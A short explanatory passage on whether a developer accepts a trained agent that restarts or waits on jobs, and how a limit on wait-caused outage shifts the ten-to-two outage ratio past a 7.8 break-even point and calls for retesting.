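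A limit can also change the decision to accept the agent. In the invented example, a needless restart caused ten minutes of outage, and the developer rejected the trained agent when a wrong wait caused two minutes. If a limit cuts the average outage from a wrong wait to one minute, the ratio of the two outages rises from 5 to 10, above the break-even point of 7.8. The developer should then repeat the test with the limit in place, because the limit may also make the agent interrupt some jobs that only needed more time.
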